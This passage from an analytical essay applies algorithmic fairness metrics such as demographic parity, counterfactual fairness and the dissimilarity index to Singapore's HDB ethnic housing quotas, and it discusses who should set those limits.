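In a single block, equal selection rates reproduce the ethnic mix of the applicants. The East block's applicants are 30 per cent Malay, so a ballot that meets demographic parity gives about 30 per cent of its flats to Malay households. If applicants have already sorted themselves by ethnicity, parity preserves the sorting. For example, if 200 Malay households apply only to one block of 100 flats and 200 Chinese households apply only to another block of the same size, each group's selection rate is 50 per cent, but no Malay household has a Chinese neighbour.

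*Fair Machine Learning Under Partial Compliance* (Dai, Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) reports a similar effect in a simulated job market with 50 employers. Some employers hire from each group in proportion to its share of their own applicants, so each of them meets demographic parity. If members of the disadvantaged group prefer these employers and other applicants prefer the rest, the workforces can become extremely segregated. The model is deliberately simple, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

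Another rule in their model matches each group's share of hires to its share of the whole population. If a group makes up 25 per cent of the population and 35 per cent of the applicants, it gets 25 per cent of the jobs. The employer then fails demographic parity among its applicants to achieve the overall mix, as HDB does when a cap binds.

Failing a fairness metric, like passing it, does not show whether an allocation serves the collective goal. Under the cap, the East block fails demographic parity even though its Malay share moves from 30 per cent towards the surrounding area's 13.6 per cent. If an official turned away every Malay applicant, the allocation would also fail demographic parity, but the block would end up with no Malay residents.

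Researchers often deliberately leave people's effects on one another out of their models. Corbett-Davies and colleagues assume no spillovers, meaning that a decision about one person doesn't affect what happens to another. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, set aside the possibility that students learn more in a diverse class. These simplifications suit a decision about who should have a blood test, but an ethnic housing policy exists because neighbours affect one another.

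### Measuring integration directly

A supporter of metrics could accept all this and propose a metric for integration. The dissimilarity index is one, and computer scientists have others. *Assigning Agents to Increase Network-Based Neighborhood Diversity* (2023) treats placing people among mixed neighbours as an algorithmic problem. *On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies* (2019) uses three of the sociologists' five measures of residential segregation to study how people's qualifications become segregated after an algorithm makes decisions about them. It plots those measures against the strictness of the fairness constraints, treating fairness and segregation as separate quantities.

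The proposal is sound to a point, because a government can measure integration. But whoever designs the metric must choose an area, a set of categories and a threshold, and these choices settle much of what people were arguing about.

The choice of area alone can reverse the result. Under the cap in the two-block example, each block has 25 Malay and 75 Chinese households, so the index across blocks is 0. Suppose each block has ten floors of ten flats, and the Malay households fill two floors and half of a third. The index across floors is then 0.93, close to complete separation. A government trying to prevent enclaves would measure across blocks, but it might measure across floors if it cared about which neighbours meet at the lift.

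The choice of categories matters just as much. Suppose one block of 100 flats has 14 Indian households and no Others, and a second has 14 households classed as Others and no Indians. Both blocks are within the Indian/Others cap of 15. The index across the two blocks is 0 if an analyst uses HDB's combined category, but the index between Indians and Others is 1 if the analyst separates them.

The formula doesn't provide a threshold either. A government could aim for an index of 0, which would give every block the same mix as the area. If the area's population is about 14 per cent Malay, each block's would be too. Wong estimated that Malay households prefer a neighbourhood that is 28 per cent Malay, so full evenness would give them half the share they prefer. HDB's cap of 22 per cent lies between the two figures. Experts in the Starrett City case put the tipping point anywhere from 1 to 60 per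 cent.

Demographic parity also depends on contested choices, such as which groups to compare and which denominator to use, but once an analyst has made them, equal rates across groups are an obvious target. Integration has no such target, because people who agree on how to measure it still disagree on how much of it they want. An index can show whether a government has reached its target, but the government has to justify the target on other grounds.

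### Policies that a whole committee would reject

Corbett-Davies and colleagues make a different objection, which applies even where neighbours don't matter. They argue that a decision-maker who strictly follows a fairness criterion can end up with a policy that is worse for all her aims, including diversity.

Their main example is a college with fewer places than applicants. Its admissions committee wants students who will graduate and also wants more students from an under-represented group. Nilforoshan and colleagues write the value of admitting an applicant as

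u(x) = r(x) + λ × 1[target group]

Here r(x) is the applicant's chance of graduating if admitted. The last term adds λ if the applicant belongs to the under-represented group and nothing otherwise. With λ = 0.25, an applicant from that group with a 50 per cent chance of graduating counts as much as one from outside it with a 75 per cent chance. Committee members may disagree about λ, but they all want more graduates and more students from the under-represented group.

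Counterfactual fairness can force such a college to admit people by lottery. Suppose Ann has a 60 per cent chance of admission and nobody has a higher one. The criterion requires that her chance would also have been 60 per cent, on average, had she belonged to the other group. If she could then have had any test score, this average covers that group's applicants at every score. None of them has a chance above 60 per cent, so all of them must have exactly 60 per cent. Everyone in Ann's group must then have 60 per cent too, because the criterion compares each of them with the other group's average. If the model also includes applicants' age, and race does not affect age, the college may choose by age but not by test score.

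An example shows why the whole committee would reject the lottery. A college has 250 places and 1,000 applicants, 400 of them from the target group. In that group, half the applicants have an 80 per cent chance of graduating and half have a 40 per cent chance. Among the other 600, half have a 90 per cent chance and half have a 50 per cent chance. On average, a lottery admits 100 students from the target group, and 165 of the 250 students graduate. If the college instead admits 110 of the strongest applicants from the target group and 140 of the strongest others, 214 graduate on average. The class is more diverse and more students graduate, so every member prefers this class, whatever their λ. Economists call the lottery "Pareto dominated".

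Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated one million applicants for places that a quarter of them could have. They tested five fairness criteria, and for each one, every policy that met it was Pareto dominated. They then prove a general result for three kinds of criteria, including counterfactual fairness and a causal version of equalised odds. It needs these conditions:

- Everyone who judges the policy ranks the applicants within each group in the same order and agrees on which applicants would be worth admitting if there were room. They may disagree on how to trade one group's applicants against the other's.
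- The applicants' values are spread out, with no large cluster at exactly the same value.
- Each group can include applicants worth admitting.

The conclusion then holds for "almost every" population, so an exception would need a coincidence. Any policy that isn't Pareto dominated uses a cut-off for each group, so with two groups the college chooses only two numbers. Two numbers usually can't meet all three requirements: filling the college's places, admitting would-be graduates at the same rate in both groups, and admitting would-be non-graduates at the same rate in both groups.

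Demographic parity adds only one requirement to the limit on places, so two cut-offs can satisfy both. The theorem therefore doesn't cover it, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues note. Parity can still harm both groups in particular cases. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) estimate that diabetes tests are worthwhile for patients with a risk above 1.5 per cent. In their American data, 93 per cent of Asian patients and 76 per cent of white patients are above that line. A clinic that tested the riskiest 85 per cent of each group would miss Asian patients with a risk of 2 per cent and test white patients with a risk of 1 per cent, who would be better off without the test.

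The theorem doesn't apply directly to HDB's ballot either. Eligible households with the same priority count equally, so their values cluster in a way that the theorem's conditions rule out. The committee's formula also counts each extra student from the target group as a gain, whereas under the EIP an extra Malay household adds to the mix in a mostly Chinese block and reduces it in a block that is already 25 per cent Malay. Young and others who reject dispersal as a goal also don't share the aims that the theorem assumes.

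If HDB tried to keep the cap and also meet demographic parity, it could still produce a policy that all its applicants would reject. In the East block, this would leave about 17 flats empty, and no applicant would gain. The households living there would be 30 per cent Malay, so the block would be no more mixed than without a cap.

Even in the college example, "everyone" covers only people who judge a policy by its results. Someone who thinks it wrong to set different cut-offs by race would accept a less diverse class with fewer graduates to avoid doing so. American colleges are also no longer allowed to use race in this way. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that a person can treat a fairness constraint as an end in itself. They object that researchers seldom say whether they are doing this, or admit how the constraint worsens other outcomes.

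### Replacing the constraint with a weight

If the criterion is only a means, a planner can drop it and include fairness among her aims, with a weight. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Fair*, work this out for free rides to court. In the United States, people who miss a court date risk arrest, and some miss it because they have no transport. The planner maximises

benefit − Σ λ_g × | spending per person in group g − average spending per person |

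where Σ adds up the gaps for all groups. A higher λ_g means that she will give up more court appearances to make spending more equal.

One study used records of 22,283 cases from the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California. If the county spent about $80,000 on the rides that prevented the most missed court appearances per dollar, it would spend $7.40 on the average white client and $5.38 on the average Vietnamese client. Vietnamese residents tend to live further from the courthouse, so their rides cost more.

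The researchers tried to set the weights by asking the public. They asked a representative sample of 136 Americans to consider a town with equal numbers of Black and white residents, where Black residents live further from the courthouse. Most respondents were willing to accept fewer court appearances overall so that more rides went to Black clients. On average, Democrats and Republicans both favoured giving Black clients about half the rides, but opinions varied widely within each party. In the 2023 paper's similar poll of 144 people, only 19 per cent chose the plan that kept the most people out of jail.

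In the simulated town behind the 2023 poll, giving half the rides to Black residents led to 710 extra court appearances, compared with 730 for the most efficient plan. Respondents who would give up 20 appearances for parity might not give up 300, and they weren't deciding about their own money. Most Singaporeans told the government's survey that the quotas are an important way to promote integration, but this doesn't show how large a loss they would accept for themselves or for a neighbour who has to sell.

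Putting a weight on a fairness metric can also make a policy very sensitive to small differences in opinion. Suppose a planner in the two-block example maximises W − λD, where W is total welfare and D is the dissimilarity index. Each swap of a Malay household in A with a Chinese household in B lowers W by 0.8 and D by about 0.027, so swaps are worthwhile only if λ is above 30. At λ = 29 she moves nobody and block A stays 40 per cent Malay, but at λ = 31 she moves 30 households in total and both blocks become 25 per cent Malay. If a poll put the public's average weight near 30, the choice between these allocations would depend on sampling error.

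A penalty on the square of D would produce results in between, because removing the last few points of segregation would then matter less than removing the first few. But Chohlas-Wood and colleagues warn that squared penalties are harder to compute in large problems, and that finding the best policy is NP-hard if the formula is unrestricted.

### The case for a hard limit

People can support the same cap without agreeing on how much weight, λ, to give integration. In the two-block example, someone whose λ is 31 and someone whose λ is 300 would both support the Malay cap of 25.

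A planner who judges policies by their results needs far more information than one who applies a cap, which only requires counting households. In *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, Card and Smith (2020) defend using this approach to criticise fairness metrics, but they accept that uncertainty, subjectivity and aggregation may make it impractical for choosing actions. HDB would have to predict how each household would fare, decide whose view of a good outcome counts, and add up gains and losses across different people.

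*Diversity as Majorization* (2026) gives this defence a mathematical form, with a rule that first limits the choice to the most diverse selections available, then picks the one whose applicants have the highest priority. No other selection of the same size does better on diversity or priority without doing worse on the other. In the paper's example, one applicant loses a place to someone with lower priority because the quota for his type is full. An authority can therefore reach a defensible compromise without deciding how much diversity is worth relative to priority. It still has to choose the numbers that define a diverse mix, and the proof takes these as given.

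Hard limits also leave officials less room for favouritism. If an official could adjust λ for each sale, she could approve a friend's buyer by deciding that mixing mattered less in that block. With a cap of 87 per cent, she only has to check whether the block has room for another Chinese household. Anyone can use HDB's online form to see whether the caps allow a sale in a given block. But HDB grants about 30 per cent of appeals, which brings back some discretion.

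Because a cap is simple, HDB applies the same limit to an owner who would lose S$12,000 as to one who would lose nothing. A cap also implies a weight, even if nobody has stated one. Someone whose λ is 10 would have left the two blocks alone, but the cap applies anyway.

### Metrics as audits

Fairness metrics are more useful for identifying who bears the burden of a policy than for deciding whether to have it. HDB could keep its caps and publish the following comparisons for each ethnic group.

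| What to compare | What a gap would show |
|---|---|
| Queue numbers | A fault in the draw, because the caps play no part in it |
| Chance of a flat, by block and after repeated ballots | Which group the caps turn away most often |
| Share of households who get the block they prefer | Losses that selection rates miss when everyone gets a flat |
| Resale prices and time to sell, compared with similar flats | What the caps cost sellers |

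A gap in queue numbers would mean something different from a gap in the chance of a flat. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues explain why with an example from speech recognition. Software that makes twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers probably has a defect, because nobody would expect one group's speech to be much harder to transcribe. Unequal error rates in a diabetes test are weaker evidence of a defect, because the groups' risks differ. There is no reason for HDB's lottery to give Malay households worse numbers, so a gap there would need fixing. A binding cap lowers their chance of a flat by design, so that gap measures how much the policy disadvantages them.

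An auditor still has to choose among measures that disagree, as Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022) show for services to homeless people in *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*. Suppose the best available help would raise one group's chance of staying housed from 40 to 90 per cent, and another's from 40 to 50 per cent. If a city raises both by 10 points, the groups gain equally, but the first is still 40 points short of what help could have achieved, while the second has no shortfall. Gain and shortfall conflict as measures of fairness here because the groups respond differently to help.

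Dai and colleagues add that an auditor should look beyond the people who applied. An employer can look fair when judged by its own applicants and unfair when judged by the population, or the reverse. An auditor of HDB should therefore also ask who stopped applying because they expected their quota to be full.

Such figures would not settle whether the caps are worth having, but they would give the government a basis for compensating sellers.

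### Who may set the limits

If a formula can't choose the goal, people have to, and it matters who they are and how they decide. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest borrowing the methods democracies use to draft laws. Singapore's caps took effect 13 days after Parliament debated them in February 1989. The risk that longer notice would have set off a rush of sales may justify the quick start, but that risk doesn't explain why the limits should last for decades without a scheduled review.

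The economist Wong writes that officials calculated the limits in 1989 from the ethnic mix at the time and how fast they expected new households to form. They set the same limits for the whole country. Both the mix and the expected growth may have changed in the 37 years since, and the government has announced one revision, in 2010.

The ethnic mix is partly a result of government policy. Speaking about immigration on 23 August 2026, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong promised that Singapore would continue to broadly maintain its current ethnic balance, CNA reported. According to The Straits Times, he said that this gives each community confidence that "their place, representation and voice in Singapore remain secure". The government therefore influences both the population shares and the housing caps it uses those shares to justify.

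If the government's promise to keep the current ethnic balance refers to residents, it also conflicts with the Indian/Others neighbourhood cap, which is already slightly below that group's share of residents. Keeping that balance would preserve the mismatch unless the government raised the cap. The conflict disappears if the promise refers to citizens, among whom the group's share is smaller, so a minority family looking for a flat would need to know which balance the government means.

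The choice of ethnic categories determines which households compete for the same quota. Benabbou and colleagues' model takes HDB's three groups as fixed, but a different division would change the results. Suppose a block has 12 Indian households and three Burmese ones, all in the Indian/Others category. The block is at its cap of 15, so a Chinese owner there can't sell to an Indian family. If HDB counted the Burmese households separately, the Indian group would have only 12 households and the sale could go ahead under the same 15 per cent limit. But separate caps of 15 per cent would also let the two groups together hold 30 per cent of the block. Either arrangement favours someone, and the dissimilarity index can't show which division is right, because an analyst has to choose the groups before calculating it.

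Owners have little opportunity to challenge the ethnic limits or categories. They can ask HDB to waive the rule for one sale, but an appeal doesn't reopen either, and HDB is judging the effect of its own rule. It is also hard to change a percentage through an election, and about three-quarters of residents belong to the group that appeals least.

WeBuildAI, a 2019 project by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, handled such decisions differently. The researchers worked with a service that delivers donated food and has to choose which charity gets each donation. Donors, volunteers, charities and staff each helped build a model of how they would weigh considerations such as distance and need. The models then voted on where the food should go. *The Right to AI* (2025) reports that participants in such projects were more inclined to trust a system when they understood how and why it used certain data.

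The comparison with HDB is limited because a food charity can bring representatives of everyone it affects into a few workshops, while Singapore has more than three million residents in public flats, and some of those affected haven't yet formed a household. *The Right to AI* accepts that participation is hard to extend to a whole country and suggests combining local decisions with national guidelines. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found no general rule for deciding who counts as a stakeholder. A simple vote among residents would give Chinese households most of the say over losses that fall mainly on minority sellers.

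A government could limit that problem by separating the questions. Parliament could decide whether to have caps, while a panel with extra places for minority owners could advise on how to divide the Indian/Others category and how much of a seller's loss the state should cover. *The Right to AI* warns that repeated consultation without visible results leads to "participation fatigue", so the panel should consider only the parts of the policy that the government is prepared to change.
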